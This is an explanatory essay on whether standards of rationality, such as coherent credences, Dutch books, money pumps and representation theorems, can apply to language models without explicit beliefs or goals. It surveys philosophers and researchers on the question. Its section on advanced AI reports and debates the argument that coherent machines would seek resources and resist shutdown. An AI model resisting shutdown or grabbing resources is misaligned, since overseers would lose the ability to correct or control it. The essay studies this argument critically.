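# Whether rationality can be defined for language models without explicit goals or beliefs

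## What does it mean to ask whether a language model is rational?

Rationality is a standard for judging beliefs and decisions. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have made it precise by requiring that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that choices maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They had in mind agents with beliefs and desires. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers train it to predict text and then adjust it with further training, but they never enter a list of beliefs or goals. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the standards of rationality apply to such a system, and about what would count as violating them.

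Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is to rain in Oxford tomorrow, and the model answers 60%. The user then offers it a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, and the model declines. By the model's own estimate, the ticket was worth more than its price, since a 60% chance of a dollar is worth 60 cents on average. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) prices bets by the same rule, multiplying the stake by the model's stated probability. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found similar contradictions in real models. They asked six small models for a probability and a decision in the same reply. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated.

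Suppose a language model says the chance of rain is 60%, then politely declines a bet on rain that is favorable at those odds. Most people would call a friend who did this without explanation irrational, but a ticket machine that displayed "60%" and then rejected the coin would be broken, not irrational. It is also possible that nothing has gone wrong with the model. "60%" is a likely answer to a question about rain, and a polite refusal is a likely reply to the offer of a bet, so perhaps the model produced two plausible pieces of text without any opinion about rain or interest in money.

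### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The layers turn an input into an output through a long series of weighted sums and simple transformations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that such networks learn their tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The output is the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. For example, after "To be or not to", the token "be" may have the highest probability.

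To write a reply, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call the draw sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. Suppose that after the offer of the ticket the network gives "accept" 70% and "decline" 30%. At temperature 1, the model declines about 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the program squares both numbers and rescales them, so refusals fall to about 16%. At temperature zero, it takes the likelier token, so the model always accepts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of anything. Yamin and colleagues sampled each model's probability five times at temperature 0.7, averaged the answers and measured how much those answers varied by chance alone.

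Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, developers run the network over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pre-trained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train the same network further on example conversations and human rankings of its answers. One common method trains a second network, called a reward model, on human ratings so that it can score answers, then uses those scores to adjust the first network's weights. Many recent models also learn during post-training to write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. The chatbot that declined the ticket is a post-trained model.

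In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed. Apart from sampling, conversations differ only in the content of the context window, the limited stretch of text that the network can process at once. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The ticket case therefore has two versions. If the user asks about rain in one conversation and offers the ticket in another, the second window doesn't contain the 60% estimate, and the two answers will be consistent only if the same weights lead to a similar estimate again. If both exchanges take place in one conversation, the window contains the estimate when the model declines the ticket, so the refusal is harder to attribute to a missing input.

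### What the model lacks, and what it may have

Here, a language model lacks explicit goals or beliefs in the sense that nobody has written into it a list of propositions with their probabilities, or a table of what each outcome is worth. An old-fashioned betting program could have both, with a few lines of code to multiply probabilities by values and compare the results. An engineer could find its entry for "rain tomorrow" and change the probability from 0.6 to 0.3. A language model's weights contain no such entry, only numbers, most of which play some part in a great many answers. The reward model comes closest to a written utility function, but it scores answers during training and is not used when the finished model replies. A developer can type "maximise profit" into the context window, but this adds a sentence about a goal to the model's input rather than giving it a utility function.

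None of this settles whether a model has beliefs or goals in some other form. We attribute beliefs to people, though no one has found a list of propositions in a human brain. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because pre-training optimises a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective explains how the model got its weights, but it is a poor description of what those weights now do. For example, nobody programs in the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, yet models favour "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, its agreement got worse, so the model had been using that information.

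Having a belief about rain would take more than containing information about it. A dictionary contains plenty of information, but Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, doubt that it knows anything.

### Belief, preference and expected utility

To believe something is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a credence from a belief about a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is almost sure of it, whereas someone who believes that the chance is 99% has an ordinary belief about a chance. Similarly, a model that writes "60%" appears to be stating a probability, and treating that number as a measure of its credence requires an argument. Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, so that its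 credence in rain and its credence in no rain add up to 1.

A preference ranks one thing above another, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If every cent counts the same, the ticket brings a gain of 50 when it rains and a loss of 50 when it does not:

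Buy: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) = 10

Decline: 0

Buying has the higher expected utility here, but the utilities depend on the agent. If losing 50 cents matters twice as much to the agent as gaining 50 cents, the first line becomes 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−100) = −10, and declining has the higher expected utility.

Yamin and colleagues state the general rule for a choice between acting and holding back. Acting is best when the probability that action is needed is at least

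cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act when needed).

For the ticket, this threshold is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. With the doubled loss, it is 100 ÷ 150, or about 0.67, which is above the model's 60%. In their experiments, the prompts supply the costs, so only one action is correct for any stated probability, though the costs in a prompt may not be the model's own utilities. In the ticket case, the user supplied no utilities, so the refusal conflicts with the 60% only if we make an assumption about the model's utilities.

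Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. The utility function would then be a summary of those preferences and need not be a quantity stored somewhere.

### Coherence and responsiveness to reasons

The fault in the ticket case, if there is one, lies in how two answers fit together. Philosophers call this kind of fault incoherence, or structural irrationality, and contrast it with substantive irrationality, the failure to respond to one's reasons. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, writes that substantively rational people believe what their evidence supports and make sensible decisions, while structurally rational people have attitudes that fit together. Worsnip and Benjamin Kiesewetter give everyday examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural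 Rationality* (2023). Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent, but she has strong reasons not to do it. Someone who intends to shop today and believes that this means getting on his bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it, is incoherent, whether or not the shopping was a good idea.

A model can also have either failing without the other. Suppose its context window contains a reliable forecast of cloudless skies, but it answers 60% and buys the ticket. Its answers are consistent with each other, but it has judged the evidence badly. The model that declined the ticket may have been exactly right about the weather, even though its answers were inconsistent.

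An observer can detect incoherence without knowing what evidence the agent has, or who is right. People who disagree about tax can agree that a man is being incoherent if he thinks all taxes are illegitimate but income tax is legitimate. This helps in practice with language models, because nobody can lay out the evidence behind an answer shaped by trillions of words. But finding incoherence doesn't show how to resolve it. In the ticket case, either assigning rain a lower probability or buying the ticket would remove the conflict.

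Philosophers disagree about how coherence relates to responsiveness to reasons. Some hold that whenever a person's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them isn't supported by reasons. Critics reply that the evidence might permit a credence of 0.60 or 0.61 in some claim, and so 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. A person who holds 0.61 and 0.40 then has two permitted credences that are incoherent because they add up to 1.01. Worsnip treats coherence and responsiveness to reasons as separate kinds of rationality, neither reducible to the other. Niko Kolodny has asked why anyone should care about coherence as such, since people normally adopt a belief because the evidence supports it, not because it fits their other beliefs. If he is right, a model's incoherence matters mainly as a sign that an answer is inaccurate or a decision is bad.

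Holding credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain at the same time breaks a synchronic requirement, one that applies at a single moment. Diachronic requirements concern change over time. The best known is conditionalisation, which requires an agent that learns a piece of evidence to adopt the credence it previously had conditional on that evidence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this requirement does not yet apply to current language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception, and because retraining or editing changes a model from outside rather than being the model's own response. The point about retraining is convincing. The point about evidence seems weaker when a user pastes a forecast into the conversation, or when the model fetches one itself through a connected tool or database.

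### Rational, irrational and arational

Hofweber and colleagues point out that "not rational" can mean two things. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms of rationality apply to her and she falls short of them. A toaster is arational, since those norms do not apply to it, and burning the bread is only a malfunction.

The word "rational" is ambiguous too. In a thin sense, which Hofweber and colleagues call deflationary, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the representational sense, its behaviour must also arise in the proper way from internal states that represent the world, as a person's action arises from her beliefs and desires. The chatbot's refusal of the ticket was rational in the thin sense if the developer trained it to decline all gambling, but not if the developer wanted a trading assistant. We can judge this without looking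 inside the model. To judge whether the refusal was rational in the representational sense, we would have to know whether the model had a credence of about 0.6 in rain and a preference for more money, and whether these states helped produce the refusal. Good behaviour is not enough for rationality in this sense. Millière and Buckner recall a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses by looking up replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Such a machine could take every favourable bet without having any beliefs about the weather.

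Hofweber and colleagues are after the representational sense, because it bears on how to explain and predict a model. If beliefs and desires produce its behaviour, people can anticipate it roughly as they anticipate one another. If some other mechanism does, they need other methods. The inquiry then breaks into three questions:

- Does the model have internal states of the right kind, such as beliefs?
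- If it does, do norms of coherence apply to those states?
- If they apply, does the model live up to them?

Refusing the ticket is irrational only if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. If the answer to either of the first two is no, the model is arational, and its refusal is at worst a malfunction. Hofweber and colleagues hold that models trained only to predict text are generally arational, but that training for truthfulness can make the norms apply.

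The questions may be hard to separate in practice. Some philosophers think that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains behaviour that is coherent and apparently rational. On that view, evidence about how well a model follows the norms is also evidence about whether it has beliefs. A model whose choices never fitted its stated probabilities would have no beliefs and so could not be irrational, and refusing the ticket could count as irrational only if many of the model's other choices made sense.

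## What do the theorems about coherent agents prove?

The rain example started with a probability and some utilities and used them to calculate which choice was better. Representation theorems work in the other direction. They start with an agent's preferences, which an observer might learn by watching it choose, and end with probabilities and utilities that fit those preferences. This approach is appealing for language models because an observer could use it without finding a belief or a goal in the weights.

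### From preferences to numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a 60% chance of a dollar and a 40% chance of nothing. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
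- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, as long as the alternative prize is the same. Someone who would rather have a dollar than a coffee would also rather toss a coin for the dollar than toss a coin for the coffee.
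- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble on X with a small enough risk of Z beats Y, and Y beats a gamble on Z with a small enough chance of X.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can find the function by offering the agent choices. Suppose the outcomes are a dollar, 50 cents and nothing, and we assign the dollar a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. We offer the agent either 50 cents for certain or some chance of the dollar, and vary the chance until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, then 50 cents has a utility of 0.7. A 60% chance of the dollar has an expected utility of 0.6, so this agent maximises expected utility by keeping its 50 cents and refusing the rain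 ticket. The end points of 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the agent's preferences then determine the utilities in between.

The proof doesn't imply that the agent consulted the figure of 0.7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, illustrates this point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert pays for every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000. No treatment falls in between, so his spending fits a price of $510,000 per life as well as it fits $590,000. Robert may think it obscene to put a price on a life, and may just move the money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

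Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He treated an act as a function from possible states of the world to possible outcomes (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). Buying the ticket, for example, assigns one outcome to rain and another to no rain. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they fit exactly one credence function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is close to independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to the choice between them.

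An agent's choices can reveal its credence. Suppose it can have a dollar if it rains or a dollar if a coin lands heads. If it chooses the rain bet, it must think rain more likely than heads, so its credence in rain is above 0.5. If it prefers a bet that pays a dollar unless two coins both land heads over the rain bet, its credence in rain is below 0.75. Bets with more coins narrow the range further. A researcher could in principle measure a chatbot's credence in rain this way without asking how likely rain is, and wouldn't use the answer if the chatbot also wrote "60%". However, the method works only if the chatbot's other choices satisfy the axioms too.

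### What incoherence costs

The theorems prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there are numbers that represent those preferences. They don't give the agent a reason to satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's contains anything about loss or exploitation. Philosophers have tried to supply a reason by arguing that incoherent agents do badly by their own standards.

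The oldest of these concerns betting. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in some proposition p and 0.375 in not-p, and treats its credence as a fair price for a bet that pays one unit. A bookmaker sells it both bets:

Price of the bet on p: 0.75

Price of the bet on not-p: 0.375

Total paid: 1.125

Total received, whether p is true or false: 1

The agent loses 0.125 for certain. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the bets from the agent instead. A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against an agent exactly when its credences violate the axioms of probability, and a similar argument supports conditionalisation as the rule for updating on evidence.

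One objection is that the agent could refuse to bet, and a chatbot that turns down all gambling will never lose the 0.125. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss is only a symptom of the agent putting two values on the same thing. The two bets together are worth exactly 1, because one of them must pay, but the agent values them at 1.125 when it considers them separately. On this view, the inconsistency is a fault even if the agent never bets. The reply still depends on treating a credence as a judgement of what a bet is worth.

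The accuracy argument does without bets. It measures how far credences are from the truth, using a penalty called the Brier score. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score adds up the squared differences, so lower is better. Here is the incoherent pair beside a coherent one:

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
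| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.203 | 0.953 |
| 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.195 | 0.945 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the truth is. If we plot the credence in p on one axis and the credence in not-p on the other, the coherent pairs form the straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The incoherent pair lies off this line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6875, 0.3125). By Pythagoras's theorem, that point is closer to both ends of the line than the incoherent pair is. Bruno de Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is, and that no other set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case. In 1998 James Joyce used results of this kind, with a wider class of penalties, to argue for probabilism.

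A coherent agent can still be inaccurate. Credences of 0.2 in p and 0.8 in not-p are coherent, but they score 1.28 if p is true, far worse than the incoherent pair. The argument also assumes that credences are supposed to match the truth, which is open to question for a system trained to match text.

The money pump is the equivalent of a sure loss for preferences. Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves him with his original slice and one penny less. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, the agent pays a penny for each swap and repeats the cycle until he has no money left.

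The textbook warns that this simple version has a serious flaw, because the pizza eater may know which offers are coming. He can then work out that if he accepts onion, he will later swap it for mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he pays his penny for the pineapple, refuses the onion and eats a slice that he prefers to the original one. The pump fails even though his preferences are still cyclic. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised more elaborate sequences of offers, intended to exploit agents even when they know every offer in advance. But even a pump that works doesn't show how the eater should rank the three toppings, since any of the six possible rankings without ties would have protected him from it.

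### The triviality objection

Whether the pizza eater is incoherent also depends on how we describe the outcomes he chooses between. His preferences form a cycle if the outcomes are onion, pineapple and mushroom. But an observer could include the topping he turned down in the description of each outcome, which gives six outcomes. Suppose "onion instead of pineapple", "pineapple instead of mushroom" and "mushroom instead of onion" have a utility of 1, and the three reverse outcomes have a utility of 0. In every choice between two slices, he then takes an outcome worth 1 over one worth 0, so his preferences no longer form a cycle and he maximises utility.

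The same trick works on any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigns a utility of 1 to following the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history, and 0 to doing anything else. By this measure, a one-line program that prints "no" whatever anyone types always gets the maximum utility, even though it refuses the rain ticket, refuses a free dollar and denies that Paris is in France. A chatbot that accepts the ticket in 70% of samples and declines in the rest is hardly more difficult to fit, because the observer can assign 1 to both replies and describe the chatbot as indifferent.

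Shah explains why the theorem rules out so little behaviour. Most of its axioms are about lotteries. If an observer knows exactly what the agent will do and what will follow, there are no lotteries, and the only remaining requirement is transitivity, which a detailed enough description of what happens always meets. A language model therefore maximises some utility function, but so does a toaster, and if rationality required only this, nothing could be irrational.

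The philosopher John Broome answered this kind of problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down a climb to stay at home would be cowardly. Maurice could say that staying at home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for such a preference, Maurice's preferences are not cyclic. The pizza eater can't use this defence unless he can explain why an onion slice is better when the alternative was pineapple.

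Broome's rule restores some content to the axioms. Suppose that only amounts of money count as outcomes for the program that prints "no". The program refuses to gain a dollar, so having the extra dollar can't be better than going without. If it already has the extra dollar, it refuses to give it up, so having it can't be worse either. An observer can still call the program a utility maximiser, but only by using a utility function that gives every amount of money the same value.

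But someone must then decide which differences are reasonable to care about, and we can't determine this from the axioms or the record of choices. If we ask Maurice, he can tell us that he was worried about cowardice, and we have other grounds for thinking that his explanations are connected with his choices. A chatbot could produce the same explanation, but whether its explanations have anything to do with its choices is part of what we are trying to find out.

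### What follows for advanced AI

The triviality objection became prominent in AI safety because of an argument about machines much more capable than people. Yudkowsky's essay makes that argument using what he calls dominated strategies, which leave the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges could account for her trades. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, any agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be following a dominated strategy.

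A highly capable machine presumably wouldn't throw away things it wants. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thinks any remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people to notice. We would then do best to think of the machine as an expected-utility maximiser. Many researchers expect such a machine to seek resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.

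Shah objects that the conclusion is too weak to justify the worry. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that ranks its exact history of twitches above every other history, yet it does not seek resources or resist being unplugged. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. The conclusion that a machine would be dangerous depends on the further assumption that it cares about outcomes in the world, which no theorem proves.

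Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a pressure could arise because an agent that keeps spending resources to return to where it started is losing by its own standards, which gives both the agent and its developers a reason to make its preferences consistent. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument add that developers increasingly train AI systems on whether they get results, and a system that kept returning to where it started would lose reward. This seems plausible for systems trained on long tasks, but it is a prediction about training and needs evidence about training to support it.

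In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell avoid the problem of the twitching robot by assigning value only to the final state. Each action in their model leads to one definite next state. Suppose an agent could reach either of two final states, X or Y, from each of two positions. If it heads for X from one position and Y from the other, it can be optimal only if X and Y are equally good. The theorem can rule out some behavior because the agent can't value the route in this model. As with Broome's rule, this depends on a decision about what counts as an outcome.

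### Incomplete preferences

Thornley attacks Yudkowsky's argument at an earlier step. He denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies. His main target is completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she may well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function fits it, since the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, yet she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

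The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferential gaps. The woman has the egg and the dollar. She has no preference between them and the album, so she might swap. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she might swap again, which would leave her a dollar down. Thornley replies that she doesn't have to make both swaps. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, she won't swap the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and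 it can reason backwards from them.

According to Thornley, the other results that Yudkowsky groups together don't fill the gap. Dutch book arguments constrain only credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

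In the discussion below Thornley's essay, Shah replied with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, then whenever it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. They agreed on the mathematics, but Shah still objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that the essay's title was bound to be true, and that the assumption more worth highlighting is that an AI has preferences at all.

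Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* defended completeness itself, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't look foolish. Some critics also think that an agent following his policy ends up coherent anyway, because once the woman has given up the egg and the dollar, she acts exactly as if she preferred the album to the egg. That accurately describes her later trades, but it doesn't show that she had the preference beforehand. If her first choice had been different, she would have acted differently afterwards.

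Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid sure losses without being an expected-utility maximiser. The woman in his example loses nothing and has no utility function. A gap in preferences like hers is easy to miss in a language model. If a model picks the egg in half of its samples and the album in the other half, it may be indifferent or it may have a gap, and an experimenter who forces a choice and counts the answers can't tell which. Adding the dollar to the egg would help, because an indifferent model should then pick the egg almost every time, while a model with a gap might go on splitting its answers.

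### Summaries of choice or causes of choice

Suppose a model passed every test of this kind, and its choices fitted a single credence function and a single utility function. Keeling and Street describe two traditional answers to whether it would then have credences and utilities. Behaviourists, who are common in economics, regard credences and utilities as formal constructs that summarise an agent's choices. Mentalists regard them as real psychological states that help cause those choices.

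The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) how little the choices settle by themselves. Take an agent whose preferences fit a credence of 0.6 in rain. We could equally say that its degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, obtained by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1. Its degree of belief in rain is then 6.4 and in no rain 4.6. These numbers violate the axioms of probability, but a different decision rule makes up for it: multiply each utility by the degree of belief, add up the results, and subtract the sum of the utilities. For the ticket, with a gain or loss of 50, this gives

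6.4 × 50 + 4.6 × (−50) − (50 − 50) = 90.

Declining still scores 0, so the agent still buys the ticket. The new rule always gives an act nine times its ordinary expected utility, so it ranks acts in the same order as the old rule. Savage's theorem yields a unique credence function only among descriptions that use the standard rule. A behaviourist can choose the standard description because it is simpler. A mentalist who thinks the agent really has a credence of 0.6, and not a degree of belief of 6.4, needs evidence besides the agent's choices.

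In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that the theorems can't be used to explain what credences and utilities are, or to justify the rules that we should have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. One difficulty is that people regularly violate the axioms. If having credences required preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, most people would have no credences, though they plainly think some things more likely than others.

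Samir Okasha argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016) that mentalism is better for describing and explaining what agents do, but that the behaviourist reading is indispensable for telling them what they ought to do. On that reading, the advice is to keep one's preferences consistent with the axioms. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) by comparing mental states with the unobservable entities of other sciences. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe, and economists may believe in credences and utilities for the same reason.

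Keeling and Street think that computer scientists who attribute credences to language models mean it in the mentalist sense. As evidence, the researchers mostly cite a model's reported confidence or how often it repeats an answer, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent patterns of choice. The researchers also hope that a model's credences will reveal something about how it processes a question. A formal summary of the model's choices couldn't do that, because the summary plays no part in producing them. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences in the mentalist sense, but find the evidence inconclusive.

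For a behaviourist, having credences and utilities just means making choices that satisfy the axioms, under some sensible limit on what counts as an outcome. A language model can therefore have them even if nobody wrote beliefs or goals into it. But this makes it hard for the model to have irrational ones. Yamin and colleagues found models whose decisions contradicted their stated probabilities, but a strict behaviourist would see no conflict between a credence and a choice, because they don't count a stated probability as evidence of a credence. If the decisions themselves violated the axioms, no credences would fit them, so the models would have none. Interpretationists, who ascribe whatever beliefs and desires best explain behaviour, can allow for some mistakes.

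In the ticket example, a mentalist can say, as most people would want to, that the chatbot was 60% confident of rain, wanted the money and failed to act accordingly. But mentalism also makes that claim harder to establish. Coherent choices wouldn't prove that the model had a credence in rain, since the program that prints "no" can be coherent too, and incoherent choices wouldn't prove that it lacked one. The mentalist has to find a state inside the network that functions as a credence and explain how it could have arisen without anyone building it in.

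## Can a system have beliefs and goals that it does not store explicitly?

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls that the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. But no line of the code was equivalent to "get the queen out early", and the habit was a by-product of everything else in the program. If the designer's remark was literally true, a system can hold a belief that nobody would find by reading its contents, and a language model could have beliefs without a written list of them.

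### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the laws of physics, which for a chess computer would require calculating the current in every circuit. Taking the design stance means assuming that the program will run as its designer intended. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a sensible move. An opponent who has never seen the code can use this last stance to predict that the program will capture an undefended queen. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

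This is a version of interpretationism. As Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to work out, and does so in many different circumstances. An apple's desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of its fall, because we could only tell when the apple has this desire by watching it fall. But a woman's desire for coffee lets us make predictions that nobody could work out from the physics of her atoms, such as that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow.

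People can be wrong when they interpret a system as having beliefs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, matched users' words to stock replies. Even if it fooled someone for an hour, we could predict its mistakes better by treating it as a table of replies than as a believer, so an interpretationist can deny that it believed anything.

Lederman and Mahowald think the case is much better for language models. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a description of Lu. The model may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this reply would involve an enormous number of weights. It is far easier, and still mostly accurate, to explain it by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. This method works even when the model makes errors.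 If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an interpreter can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

### Radical interpretation and charity

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from scratch, a project that Davidson named radical interpretation. In Lewis's version, we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Davidson allows the interpreter only facts about behaviour, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers can read every number inside a language model. Lewis would accept those numbers as evidence of what the model believes, but Davidson's interpreter couldn't use them.

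Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are hard to separate. Suppose he says an unfamiliar word whenever it rains, and then says it once under a clear sky. He may think it is raining, or the word may mean "damp", or he may be joking. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to start by assuming that Karl is right about most things and that his beliefs largely fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that this assumption suits only some kinds of question. For example, we assume that a foreign speaker knows whether there are chairs in the room, but not that he understands monetary policy.

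Lewis's principle of charity allows for more error than Davidson's, because Lewis would have us attribute to a person the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. If a developer trained a model only on texts in which Lyon is the capital of France, Lewis's principle would support attributing that false belief to the model, whereas Davidson's would give us a reason to look for another interpretation first.

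### Dispositions and inner states

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies to act, whether or not anyone is trying to interpret them. Roughly, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act as if it will rain. But how someone acts in the rain depends on whether she wants to stay dry. Robert Stalnaker therefore defined belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Put more simply:

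- To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.
- To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true.

It follows that a system with no desires has no beliefs either, and that a single action rarely reveals a belief. When the chatbot declines the rain ticket, it may want money and think rain is unlikely, or it may want to avoid gambling even though it thinks rain is likely. To find out which, an observer has to make other offers. If the chatbot buys a ticket that pays when there is no rain, it isn't avoiding gambling.

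*AI Wellbeing* concludes that a dispositionalist must check whether a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. In one of its examples, Park and colleagues (2023) built agents from a language model and included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in one agent's description. Although this goal was written down, on Stalnaker's definition the agent wants the party only if it tends to act in ways that would make the party happen.

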